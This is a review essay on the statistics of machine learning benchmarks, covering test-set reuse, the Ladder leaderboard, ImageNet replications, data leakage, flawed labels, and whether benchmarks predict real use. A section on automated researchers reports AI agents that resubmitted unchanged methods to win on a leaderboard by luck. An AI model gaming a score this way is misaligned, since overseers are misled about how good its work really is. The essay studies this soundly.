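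*Benchmarking locally hosted language models for journal editorial work* (2026) found that no model led on every task, so it assigned different models to different jobs, including one to checking figures and another to looking up references. The evidence for some of these assignments was thin. One was based on a single manuscript, and the choice of model for checking figures was based on five errors.

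A low win rate may mean that A is a specialist, or that A is no better than B and got lucky on one task, and Oh's checks can't distinguish between the two. Oh attributes the high fragility on TabArena to specialization, because methods based on decision trees lead on some kinds of tables and neural networks on others.

Repeated runs can show whether a change in ranking between tasks is real, as they did when DDPG won on one simulated robot and TRPO on another. To show that A is better for a certain kind of task, researchers also need to define that kind of task in advance and test A on new examples of it. The fifth task in the five-task table may represent a whole class of problems on which A is much better, or it may be the only such problem.

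## Reusing the same test data for years

More than 15,000 papers have reported results on CIFAR-10, according to Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The benchmark has only 10,000 test images, which researchers have used again and again. When they use earlier scores to decide what to try next, the test data are no longer independent of the models, and scores can rise without any real improvement, a problem called adaptive overfitting.

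### How luck accumulates

Suppose a model gets 90.0% on 10,000 test images, and a researcher makes a change that has no effect on its expected error. The change still alters which images the model gets right, and by chance it gets 15 more right on this test set. The score is now 90.15%, so the researcher keeps the change and builds on it. The next useless change happens to lower the number by 10, so the researcher drops it. After many rounds, the model contains only changes that happened to help on these images, so its score has gone up even though it would do no better on new ones.

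Reporting the best of several scores can also inflate the result without such back-and-forth, because the best score is usually a lucky one. In a simulation by the blogger levon003, a researcher tries 24 hyperparameter settings, scores each on the same 100 test examples and reports the best. Over 600 repetitions, the reported accuracy was 1.5 points too high on average.

There is a limit to how large this second kind of error is likely to be. For one model $f$ that the researcher fixed in advance, and $n$ independent test examples, a result called Hoeffding's inequality states that

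$$P(|\hat{R}(f) - R(f)| > \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

With $k$ such models, the chance that at least one measured error is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $k$ times as large. Setting $2k e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$ equal to an acceptable risk $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For 1,000 models, 10,000 examples and a 5% risk, the margin is $\sqrt{\ln(40{,}000)/20{,}000} = 0.023$. So with 95% confidence, all 1,000 scores are within 2.3 points of the models' true accuracies. A million models would raise the margin only to 3.0 points, because the number of models is inside a logarithm.

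This guarantee weakens if each model depends on earlier scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, analyze this case by counting every model the researcher might have tested, and not just the ones that were tested in the end. Suppose the researcher picks one of two next models after each score, depending on whether it went up. There is one possible first model, two possible second models, four possible third models and so on, for a total of $2^k - 1$. The formula has to cover all of them:

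| Models tested | Margin if fixed in advance (points) | Margin if each depends on earlier scores (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 18.7 |

Ten steps of this kind weaken the guarantee as much as testing 1,000 models fixed in advance. But these margins cover the worst case, and typical errors are much smaller. In the simulation with 24 settings, the formula allows an error of up to 18.5 points, but the average error was 1.5 points.

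### How the Ladder limits the damage

A participant who wants to exploit a leaderboard can come close to the worst case. Blum and Hardt describe a contest in which every answer is 0 or 1. The participant submits lists of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and then submits their majority vote. Each kept list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden answers and 1,000 random lists, the final list gets about 61% right on average, but the participant would still get 50% on new examples.

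*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) points out that cross-validation does not solve the general problem, because researchers still use the same data to choose a model and to judge it.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, gives participants less information. The leaderboard shows a new error rate only if it beats the participant's previous best by more than a fixed margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. It also rounds what it shows to a multiple of the margin. With a margin of 1 point, four submissions might look like this:

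| Submission | Actual test error (%) | Error shown (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 30 |
| 2 | 29.8 | 30 |
| 3 | 29.4 | 30 |
| 4 | 28.7 | 29 |

The participant can't see that the second and third submissions did slightly better than the first, and so can't build on differences that may be luck. An error rate can fall by more than a point only about 100 times before it reaches zero, so the displayed scores can follow far fewer possible paths. For 10,000 examples and a 5% risk of failure, Blum and Hardt's theorem guarantees that the best displayed score is within about 16 points of the truth after 1,000 submissions. That guarantee is loose, but the margin grows only to about 19 points after a million submissions.

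The Ladder did much better than this in experiments. When Blum and Hardt tried their own attack on it, the displayed scores were only slightly too good. The same attack strongly inflated the scores under the rule used by Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions. They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The Ladder's ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's, because little overfitting had occurred.

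Blum and Hardt suggest one reason for this is that researchers are in effect already following the Ladder when they use test scores only to check whether a new method does much better than the previous best.

### What new test data revealed

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 to check for adaptive overfitting. Most researchers report ImageNet scores on its validation set, so Recht and colleagues recreated that set. They collected photographs from the same website and a similar period, gave online workers instructions close to the original ones, and selected 10,000 images. They then ran dozens of published models on these images.

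Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The drop has three possible causes, which Recht and colleagues separate as follows:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'}).$$

Here $L$ is a model's error rate, $S$ and $S'$ are the old and new test sets, and $D$ and $D'$ are the sources they come from. The first difference on the right is adaptive overfitting. The second arises if the new images are harder. The third is due to chance and is unlikely to exceed 1 point with 10,000 images.

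To tell the first two causes apart, Recht and colleagues compared weaker and stronger models. The stronger ones were mostly newer and had benefited from more years of test-set reuse, so adaptive overfitting should have made them drop the most. They dropped less. On ImageNet, a model's new accuracy was approximately

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{orig}} - 20.2\%,$$

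so models with 70% and 80% on the old test set would get 57.5% and 68.6% on the new one. The 10-point lead grows to 11 points. On CIFAR-10, each point of improvement on the old images corresponded to 1.69 points on the new ones.

Small differences in image selection could explain the drop. Recht and colleagues made another version of the new ImageNet test set, using the images that the most workers had matched to their class. Average accuracy on that version was 2 points higher than on the original test set.

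This experiment couldn't rule out that reuse had inflated every model's score by about the same amount. Kaggle contests provide a cleaner test. Participants see their scores on one part of the test data, but the final ranking is based on another part that nobody has used before. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two rankings in 120 contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. However, Kaggle limits how often participants can submit, whereas researchers who download a benchmark can test on it as often as they like.

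Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, deliberately broke the rule against choosing settings by test score. They used five benchmarks, two with images or similar signals and three with text, and eight network designs for each. They tried 30 random settings per design, chose the best by either validation or test score, and repeated this 30 times with new data splits, training 36,000 models in total. Choosing by test score raised the reported accuracy by about 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on RTE, a small language test.

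Fregonara and colleagues tuned all eight designs on the test data and compared the rankings with those from proper tuning. The rankings were identical on three benchmarks. On each of the other two, one pair of adjacent designs swapped places, but the top design stayed the same. But the settings were chosen at random, without using earlier scores, so the experiment measures the luck of taking the best of 30 tries, not the luck that builds up when each choice depends on earlier scores.

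### The case for rankings

Recht and colleagues mostly tested existing trained models, without retraining the methods behind them. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) came closer to retraining in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, where they took 16 networks trained on ImageNet and continued training them on each of 12 other image datasets. After this further training, the correlation between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the new data was 0.96.

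Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) went further in *ImageNot* and trained methods from scratch on a dataset they made as different from ImageNet as they could. ImageNot is the same size, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 images per class, but its classes are different and deliberately arbitrary. A program picked the images from a huge web collection by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions, and no person labeled them, so many labels are wrong.

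Salaudeen and Hardt knew the ImageNet ranking and could have kept adjusting methods until it reappeared. To prevent this, they fixed the rules of tuning beforehand and gave every method the same budget. They then trained nine well-known designs. From worst to best on ImageNet, these were AlexNet, VGG, MobileNet, DenseNet, Inception, ResNet, the Vision Transformer, ConvNeXt and EfficientNet. The best accuracy on ImageNot was about 60%, compared with 85% on ImageNet, but all nine designs ranked in the same order. A random order would have had a 1 in 362,880 chance of matching. The relative improvements over AlexNet also matched closely, with a correlation of 0.99.

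In the essay for the Max Planck Institute, Hardt uses such results to defend benchmarks in general. Hardt accepts most of the usual criticisms, including that researchers overfit to benchmarks and that scores misrepresent what models can do. Benchmarks also broke the rules of statistics from the start, because anyone could download the test sets. Yet researchers made real progress by competing on them, so they must have worked in some sense. Hardt's explanation is that scores change sharply even between similar datasets, while the order of methods largely stays the same. Hardt therefore calls rankings, rather than scores, "the primary scientific export" of benchmarks.

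A researcher deciding which of two designs to build on needs to know only which one ranks higher. It does no harm if years of reuse have inflated every score by 2 points, or if the test images are easier than those in the real world. Even wrong labels may not matter much. If researchers in the 2010s had competed on ImageNot instead of ImageNet, they would apparently have recognized the same designs as improvements. Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that a good benchmark should above all provide robust rankings.

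Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how an order can survive when scores do not. Each network $j$ has a skill $s_j$, and the difficulty of the images follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Under their assumptions, the network's accuracy is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{s_j - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Harder images lower every network's accuracy, but the more skilled network always stays ahead. If the fraction is 1.0 for one network and 1.5 for another, their accuracies are 84% and 93%. Harder images that lower both values by 0.5 would reduce the accuracies to 69% and 84%. The order is the same, and the lead has grown from 9 points to 15.

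Recht and colleagues present this only as an illustration, but it also implies that leads can grow on harder images even without overfitting, so the slope of 1.11 on ImageNet does not rule out a little adaptive overfitting in the newest models. The methods' ranking is also certain to stay the same only if a single number describes each method's skill. It can change if methods are good at different things, as DDPG and TRPO were on the simulated robots.

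ImageNot is strong evidence that the major advances on ImageNet were real, but it doesn't show that the network designs were responsible for them. Salaudeen and Hardt started from each design's published ImageNet settings, and the newer designs came with more elaborate training recipes. For example, the recipes for ConvNeXt and EfficientNet blended pairs of training images and averaged the model's parameters over the course of training, while those for AlexNet and VGG did neither. The ranking that held up therefore applies to whole methods, including their training techniques.

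### What this implies for a half-point gain

The nine designs in ImageNot range from 57% to 85% accuracy on ImageNet, with an average gap of 3.5 points between neighboring designs. A new method typically leads by much less, and close rankings are less stable. In the study by Recht and colleagues, the model that ranked first on the original ImageNet images, with 82.9%, came third on the new ones, and the model that had ranked fourth, with 82.5%, came first. When Salaudeen and Hardt trained their nine designs on CIFAR-10 three times each, the error bars of most of the best ones overlapped. In the photo contest that Blum and Hardt analyzed, only two of the nine submissions below the leader were significantly worse than it after a correction for the number of comparisons.

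A half-point gain can also come entirely from tuning the new method on the test data. On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, Fregonara and colleagues found that the language model DeBERTa scored 86.2% and RoBERTa 86.0% when both were tuned properly. When only RoBERTa was tuned on the test data, it moved ahead with 87.1%. Across the five benchmarks, 18 of the 40 designs moved up in the ranking when each was the only one tuned on the test data. Test-set tuning can distort rankings unless every method gets about the same amount of it.

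The choice of methods also limits what these studies can show. Salaudeen and Hardt looked for influential designs and used their availability in popular software libraries as a sign of influence. Thousands of people had already used these designs on their own data, and a design that worked only on ImageNet would probably have dropped out of use. So even though these designs keep their order on new data, a method from a single unreplicated paper may not keep its place. To test that fairly, researchers would need to take a random sample of published claims, including forgotten ones, and retrain those methods on new data.

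Even the large gains on ImageNet do not carry over everywhere. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tuned 19 networks on six image datasets that experts had collected for practical purposes, such as detecting eye disease. Among networks above 70% on ImageNet, those that scored 10 points higher on ImageNet scored at most about half a point higher on four of the six datasets. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) found a similar weakening with improved labels for the ImageNet images themselves. Gains on the original labels closely tracked gains on the improved labels among the weaker half of the models, but less closely among the strongest.

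Hardt extends the defense of rankings to current language models only with changes. On ImageNet, every method learned from the same training data, but developers of language models choose their own, and outsiders usually don't know what a model has seen. Hardt compares a model prepared for the test to a student who has crammed for an exam and gets a better grade than a more able classmate. In the extreme case, the model has already seen the test questions, as the Qwen model apparently had with MATH-500. Hardt's remedy is to train every model further on the same task-specific data before testing, so that all are equally prepared. Hardt also acknowledges that many language-model leaderboards combine many tasks, which makes their rankings less stable.

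Even a stable ranking of language models would not show which methods are better, because companies also use different data and amounts of computation. Salaudeen and Hardt could compare methods on ImageNot because they trained every model on the same images. Few people can afford to train a set of large language models on the same data.

### When AI agents search for methods

AI agents can now propose, train and score hundreds of methods, so they can reuse the same test data far more than a human team would. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to find training methods that reduce ten faults in small language models, such as deception and giving in to a user's false beliefs. Five agents at a time worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent looked at the results so far, wrote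 a training program, and submitted the trained model for scoring on three to five benchmarks. The agents never saw the test questions, but they shared a leaderboard with all the scores and built on whatever had worked. They proposed 1,601 methods in total.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best of about 150 scores for a fault is partly due to luck. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a standard error of 1 point, the top score would be about 2.6 points too high on average. In 26 cases, an agent tried to exploit this by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model." One of these reruns reached the top three on its leaderboard. The Ladder would have removed most of the incentive to do this, because it hides small improvements.

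Chen and colleagues protected their conclusions with two further tests that the agents knew nothing about.

| Evaluation | What the agents saw | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five benchmarks per fault | All scores | The agents decided what to try next |
| One hidden benchmark per fault | Nothing | The researchers chose among the leading methods |
| Petri, an automated audit that tries to provoke bad behavior in conversation | Nothing | Final test |

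Chen and colleagues used the hidden benchmark to choose methods, so its scores for those methods were no longer unbiased. They therefore treat it as validation data for that choice and rely on Petri, which they did not use to select anything. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models in almost all of the Petri audits. For all ten faults, the method at the top of the leaderboard, which was not selected by hidden score, also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

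The number of benchmarks also mattered. When the agents could see scores from only one, the resulting method did not generalize. New questions from the same benchmark might not have revealed this failure, because a method can exploit the benchmark's style without overfitting to its particular questions.

It is unclear whether the habits that protected ImageNet will protect benchmarks from agents. Human researchers may ignore small differences between scores, but an agent that costs about $4 an hour can follow up on every one. The Ladder's guarantee also weakens if a participant has several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test examples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so it would need 100 times as many if someone ran 100 agents with separate accounts.

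However, Recht and colleagues suggest that reusing test data may do little harm when the competing models are all similar. The agents' ideas were similar too, and 98% of the methods proposed to address models giving in to users' false beliefs used the same basic approach.

The final tests compared the winning methods with untrained models, and the gap between them was large. This is good evidence that the agents found methods that work, but much weaker evidence that each winner is better than the method in second place, which may have trailed only by luck.

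## Whether the benchmark matches the real problem

A method can win a fair and precise benchmark comparison and still be the wrong choice in practice, because the real problem differs from the benchmark. In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, Hand (2006) argued that such differences might cancel out much of the reported progress in classification, the task of sorting cases into classes such as good and bad loans. Several researchers replied in the same journal that they accepted most of Hand's premises but disagreed about the conclusion.

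### Hand's argument

New methods bring diminishing returns because simple methods pick up the largest patterns in the data and leave only smaller ones to find. If a simple method cuts the error rate from 40% to 15%, all later methods together can cut it by at most another 15 points, and usually less, because some errors are unavoidable.

To measure this, Hand took ten datasets at random and compared linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936, with the best published result Hand could find for any method. Hand then calculated how much of the best method's improvement over a default rule, which puts every case in the largest class, the linear method achieved. Ellington and colleagues later used the same calculation to measure the strength of a simple baseline. On the Segmentation dataset, the default rule had an error of 76%, the linear method 8.3% and the best method 1.4%, so the linear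 method's share was $(76 - 8.3)/(76 - 1.4)$, or about 91%. The share was above 90% on seven of the ten datasets, and the lowest was 85%.

Hand also argued that the cases a classifier is used on often differ from its training data. In one example, Hand used records of 92,258 customers who took out two-year loans from a British bank between 1993 and 1997. Hand trained the linear method and a decision tree on alternate customers from the first 5,000, then tested both on customers not used for training, in the order they had arrived. The tree did better at first, but its lead faded at around the 40,000th customer. The bank could first have used the tree at roughly that point, because it had to wait two years to find out who repaid.

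In real problems, the labels and the goal are often uncertain. A bank may count customers as defaulting when they fall three months behind, and later decide that four months would be more useful. It may also not know how much each kind of mistake costs, and most comparisons treat all mistakes as equally bad.

Even a few wrong labels can change a lending decision. Suppose that 5% of the customers in each class have the wrong label. An applicant with a 90% chance of repaying then appears to have a chance of $0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.86$, so the apparent odds of repayment fall from 9:1 to about 6:1. A bank that lends only at odds of 8:1 or better would wrongly reject this applicant.

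Hand concluded that such uncertainties can be larger than the small gains from later methods, so much of the apparent progress may be an illusion.

This conclusion also assumes that a change in customers hurts the more complex method more. If both methods' error rates rise by 5 points, a 1-point lead remains. Hand's reason for expecting the complex method to lose more is that broad patterns in the data tend to last longer than the fine detail that complex methods capture. But the bank data are a single example, with one tree and one linear method.

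### The replies

Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, agreed that later gains are usually smaller, that the evidence for new methods is often weak, and that researchers neglect problems such as changing data. But Friedman, who had helped develop some of the newer methods, denied that this made the advances illusory.

On Segmentation, the linear method makes nearly six times as many errors as the best method. On six of the ten datasets, it makes at least 45% more. Friedman pointed out that if a program that reads zip codes makes twice as many errors, the post office pays twice as much to deal with misdirected mail. He had never seen a problem in which costs followed Hand's ratio.

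Friedman's comparison is the more useful one for someone deciding whether to switch methods. In 1,000 Segmentation cases, the default rule makes 760 errors, the linear method 83 and the best method 14. Switching from the linear method to the best one could therefore avoid 69 errors. The 677 errors that the linear method already avoids are irrelevant to that choice. The figure of 14 may be somewhat too low, because it is the best of many published results.

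Friedman also argued that a method may be a real advance even if the evidence for it is doubtful. Practitioners try many new methods and forget most of them, but a few prove useful and stay in use. Friedman thought enough evidence had built up to count two recent families, support vector machines and ensemble methods, as major advances. Boosting, for example, is an ensemble method that trains a series of simple models, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and combines their predictions.

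Friedman noted that almost all modern methods have a setting that limits how closely they fit the training data. A researcher who expects the data to change can choose a looser fit. Many older methods offer little such control, and some fail completely when there are more variables than cases. Friedman also expected data in science and engineering to change less than data about customers.

The other replies mostly concerned particular premises. One was diminishing returns, which are common but not guaranteed. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, supported this premise with results for very small decision trees on 15 datasets. On one dataset, accuracy was 33.3% with no tree, 91.9% with a one-level tree and 95.7% with a two-level tree. But on four datasets the second level added more than the first, and on one of these accuracy went from 52.2% to 66.1% and then to 86.9%. Stine (2006),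 in *Comment*, made up an example in which four variables, added one at a time, explain 3%, 11%, 24% and finally 100% of the variation.

Holte also showed that researchers can compare classifiers without knowing the costs of mistakes. They can plot each classifier's expected cost across the full range of costs and class frequencies, and see where each one is better. On a set of Japanese credit data, a full decision tree was better in one part of this range and a one-level tree was better in the rest. Holte acknowledged that the technique does not cover other kinds of change in the data.

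Gayler (2006), in *Comment*, supported Hand, drawing on experience in credit scoring. Lenders could earn a great deal from slightly better predictions, yet they mostly used simple regression models. When a lender starts using a new model, the model's oldest training data are commonly three years old, and the lender may use the model for another three years. Stine had a similar experience with a model for choosing job applicants. It took two years to learn which employees succeeded, and by then the economy had changed. The company had also redesigned its application form around the questions the model relied on. The model was disappointing, but Stine doubted that any model would have worked well after these changes, so the case does not show that such changes affect simple models less.

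In *Rejoinder*, Hand (2006) agreed that the newer methods were significant advances and said the original claim was only that people had exaggerated their practical impact. Hand accepted the zip code example, since handwriting changes little, but would not put much trust in a fall in errors from 0.1% to 0.01% where a slight shift in the data could outweigh it. When Stine asked for real cases in which complex models failed, Hand replied that somebody could build an even more elaborate model to handle any such case. On this view, simple methods are safer when nobody knows how the problem will change.

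That reply makes the claim hard to test one case at a time, but researchers can train many methods on old data and see which do best on newer data.

### What later methods showed

In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) ran such a test with 18 methods on eight industrial datasets, for tasks such as predicting loan defaults and delivery times. They trained every method on earlier records and tested it on later ones. The table gives some results. The loan score is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen customer who repaid, so guessing would score 0.5.

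| Method | Average rank on eight datasets | Loan default score |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 2.9 | 0.867 |
| Plain neural network | 5.0 | 0.855 |
| ModernNCA | 5.6 | 0.853 |
| TabR | 6.0 | 0.850 |
| Linear model | 8.8 | 0.817 |

Boosted trees kept a clear lead over the linear model on newer data, even in lending, the field Hand and Gayler knew best. This supports Friedman. How large the lead seems still depends on how it is described. The linear model achieves 86% of XGBoost's gain over guessing but puts 38% more pairs of customers in the wrong order than XGBoost does.

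The results for newer methods fit Hand's suspicion better. TabR and ModernNCA, which look up similar training cases when they make a prediction, had beaten boosted trees on common benchmarks. On these eight datasets, they ranked below a plain neural network. The datasets have unusually many variables, which may be part of the reason. To isolate the effect of time, Rubachev and colleagues also split the same data at random for four of the methods. XGBoost's lead over the neural networks was larger with random splits than with splits by time. Most common benchmarks use random splits, and researchers often have no alternative. Of 100 datasets that Rubachev and colleagues examined, 53 may contain changes over time, but only 15 include the dates needed to test for them.

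Deep learning is the strongest evidence that large advances were still to come. The MNIST task is much like reading zip codes. Even on its 1999 leaderboard, the linear classifier captured about 87% of the possible gain by Hand's ratio but made 17 times as many errors as the best network. The later gains on ImageNet largely carried over to new images. Hand had not ruled out such advances, and guessed that the next major ones would come from more powerful data storage and processing. Friedman was right that some newer methods were major advances. Hand's warning holds up best for small leads on data about people and markets, where conditions change.

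### Leakage between training and test data

A benchmark can also be easier than the real problem because of leakage, a mistake that gives a model information it would not have in real use. For example, a program that predicts high blood pressure may see whether the patient takes drugs for it, or the same patient may appear in both the training and the test data.

In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) found 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields that together identified 294 papers affected by leakage. They regard this count as a lower bound, but it does not show how common leakage is because they did not start from a representative sample of papers.

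They then studied one subject in detail, the prediction of civil wars, and found 12 papers with complete code and data. Four had leakage, and these were the only four that claimed complex methods beat the much older logistic regression. In three, the errors involved how researchers had filled in missing values. In the fourth, the models used variables that stood in for the outcome.

After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex methods were no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the fourth, their lead on the same kind of score as in the loan example fell from 0.14 to 0.01. Leakage had affected both kinds of method, but the complex ones picked up the false patterns more easily, so it produced a false ranking as well as inflated scores. Civil wars are rare, so complex methods might still do better with more data. One of the other papers had only 11 outbreaks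 in its test data, and its model's score of 0.85 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95.

Standard benchmarks have leakage too. Rubachev and colleagues found it in 11 of the 100 datasets they examined, with causes such as near-duplicate records and unsuitable splits.

### Wrong labels and trivial problems

Anomaly detection means finding unusual events in a series of measurements, such as a fault in a spacecraft's sensor readings. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) examined the datasets that most papers on the subject used and found that a single line of code could solve many of the problems. In the most cited collection, from Yahoo, one line was enough for 316 of the 367 series (86.1%). For 193 of these, the line simply flagged every point where the value jumped by more than a fixed amount. Wu and Keogh searched for the best settings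 separately for each series, so comparing the one-line rule with a published detector would not be fair. But their results show that a high score on these datasets is little evidence that a complex method is worth having.

Many labels also looked wrong. A popular dataset of taxi demand in New York has five labeled anomalies, including Christmas and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that deserved a label just as much, such as Independence Day, Labor Day and the protests after a grand jury declined to indict police officers over the death of Eric Garner. A detector that found only those unlabeled events would get the worst possible score.

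In some of the collections, anomalies tend to come near the end of a series, so a program that always picks the last point has a good chance of being right. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) agrees that most popular datasets are unsuitable but notes that this pattern may be realistic, since machines usually run normally before they fail.

Wu and Keogh concluded that even an average lead of 20% on these datasets would not show that one method is better than another. They built a new archive in which each test series has exactly one anomaly. They did not rerun the published detectors on it, so their paper does not show which of the old rankings would hold. Some researchers have since changed how they test. *PaAno* (2026), for example, uses a newer benchmark with corrected labels and drops point adjustment, a scoring rule that credits a detector with a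 whole anomalous stretch if it flags any single point in it.

Similar doubts have arisen about the models scientists use to predict the forces between atoms when searching for new materials. According to *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026), the top scores on the main leaderboard are now so close that further gains may reflect errors in the reference data. *MLIPAudit* (2025) cites a study of three models that had very similar errors in predicting forces but differed widely when researchers used them to find stable arrangements of atoms.

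### Benchmarks as measures of general ability

A benchmark with perfect data can still mislead people who assume it measures everything its name suggests. Raji and colleagues compare some benchmarks to a museum in a children's book that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms include "The Carrot Room" and "The Tall Hall," but a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

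Raji and colleagues' main examples are ImageNet and GLUE. One of ImageNet's creators described it as an attempt to map the entire world of objects, and GLUE's creators presented it as a test of general language understanding. Raji and colleagues argue that no finite dataset can measure such broad abilities. They also object that researchers assembled these tasks largely from what was easy to obtain, without a theory of what seeing or understanding language involves. The early speech recognition contests avoided this problem because their task, transcribing speech, was close to the practical goal. Raji and colleagues do not deny that benchmarks are useful, but they object to inferring a general ability from a score on particular tasks.

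Some evidence suggests that benchmarks measure something broader than their own questions. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) presents BenchPress, which predicts a model's missing score on one benchmark from other scores. The predictions put two models in the right order 92.1% of the time when the models were at least five points apart, and 88.0% of the time when they were at least two points apart.

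The agreement among benchmarks is evidence against the idea that each one is an arbitrary collection with its own ranking. But they could agree because they resemble one another, or because developers prepare their models for all of them. To find out whether the rankings also match performance in real use, researchers have to measure that performance.

### Benchmark rankings compared with real use

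In *CodeReviewBench*, Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) compared a benchmark with evidence from practice for AI tools that review code changes. The benchmark consists of 50 proposed changes in which experts labeled 136 problems. The researchers also collected hundreds of thousands of reviews from public projects and used a language model to judge whether developers had acted on each suggestion.

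They calculated two quantities in both settings. Precision $P$ is the share of a tool's suggestions that were useful, meaning that they matched an expert's label or that a developer acted on them. Recall $R$ is the share of the relevant problems that the tool found. A common overall score combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

For the eleven tools that appeared in both rankings, the rank correlation between benchmark and practice was 0.69 for precision but −0.05 for $F_1$. The benchmark therefore predicted fairly well which tools make useful suggestions, but it did not predict which would rank highest overall when judged by developers' actions.

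Zhang and colleagues had expected recall to cause disagreement, because experts try to label every problem while developers fix only what matters to them at the time. The experts' list was also incomplete. In 41 cases, at least three tools flagged a concern that was not on it.

The correlation for precision is uncertain because it is based on only 11 tools, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.12 to 0.94. Developers' actions are also an imperfect standard, since developers may fix what is easy and ignore what is important. To check this, experts rated 150 suggestions without knowing what the developers had done. The tools' accuracy by these ratings had a correlation of 0.69 with their precision in practice. Two of the paper's authors work for companies whose tools it ranks.

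The benchmark was better at detecting whether a single tool had improved. In five cases where a tool's $F_1$ in practice changed abruptly, Zhang and colleagues had benchmark results from before and after. The benchmark score moved in the same direction all five times.

Online shops can test their algorithms more directly with A/B tests, in which they randomly assign users to different versions of a product and compare the results. In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) ran a large live experiment at the German retailer OTTO. They found that some scores calculated from past data aligned with how often customers clicked on recommended products and how many they bought. Companies can use such experiments to learn which benchmark scores to trust.

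Language models raise a further difficulty because people change their behavior to suit the model. If users respond to a better model by bringing it harder writing tasks, its ratings may not rise, even though it would win on any fixed set of tasks. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) concludes that a benchmark cannot predict the result of an A/B test without information about how people's requests will change.

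A/B tests can also pick the wrong winner. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) showed that A/B tests can do this more often than comparisons on past data, even though A/B tests measure each algorithm's performance more accurately. An A/B test lacks the advantage of comparing both algorithms on the same examples, because each algorithm serves different users.

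## Why the assumptions go unexamined, and what has been tried against it

Many of the people who produce benchmark tables already know the tables' weaknesses. Herrmann and colleagues cite warnings that go back to a 1988 editorial, and they are most worried that these warnings still need repeating. They blame a general lack of awareness, along with pressure to publish positive results, rather than dishonesty. Oh puts more weight on incentives, arguing that experienced researchers know rankings are noisy but that this knowledge changes nothing because conferences don't penalize claims that go beyond the evidence.

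Courses and guidelines should help if the assumptions go unexamined because of ignorance, while if incentives are the cause, somebody has to change what authors gain and lose. Ignorance surely plays some part, since new researchers join the field every year. But it can't easily explain why researchers still so often disregard the well-known and widely cited advice that Dietterich gave in 1998 and Demšar in 2006.

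### What reviewers reward

An author who doubts a winning result can tune the baselines further, add seeds or add datasets, all of which take time and computing power. These checks could leave the author without a paper, and many reviewers would have accepted the result without them. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) describes the uneven checking that results. Inventors look for a bug when their new method does badly, but they tend to accept a bad result for a competing method.

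Reviewers add to the pressure. According to Dehghani and colleagues, nearly every researcher eventually gets a review complaining that the method was not tested on a well-known dataset or did not reach the state of the art on another. Authors learn to choose safe benchmarks. Dehghani and colleagues checked papers with more than 500 citations that proposed improvements to pretrained language models, and all of them reported results on GLUE.

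A benchmark can keep this status despite serious flaws. SNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers found that a program could often guess the answer from only one of the two sentences, but people working on the problem saw SNLI as practically mandatory. Orr and Kang (2024) note in *AI as a Sport* that people who build a better dataset often have to present it as a supplement to the old one.

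Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how much researchers concentrate on a few datasets. They took 26,691 papers from Papers With Code, a website that recorded which datasets papers used, and sorted them into 133 tasks. For each task they calculated the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality:

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}},$$

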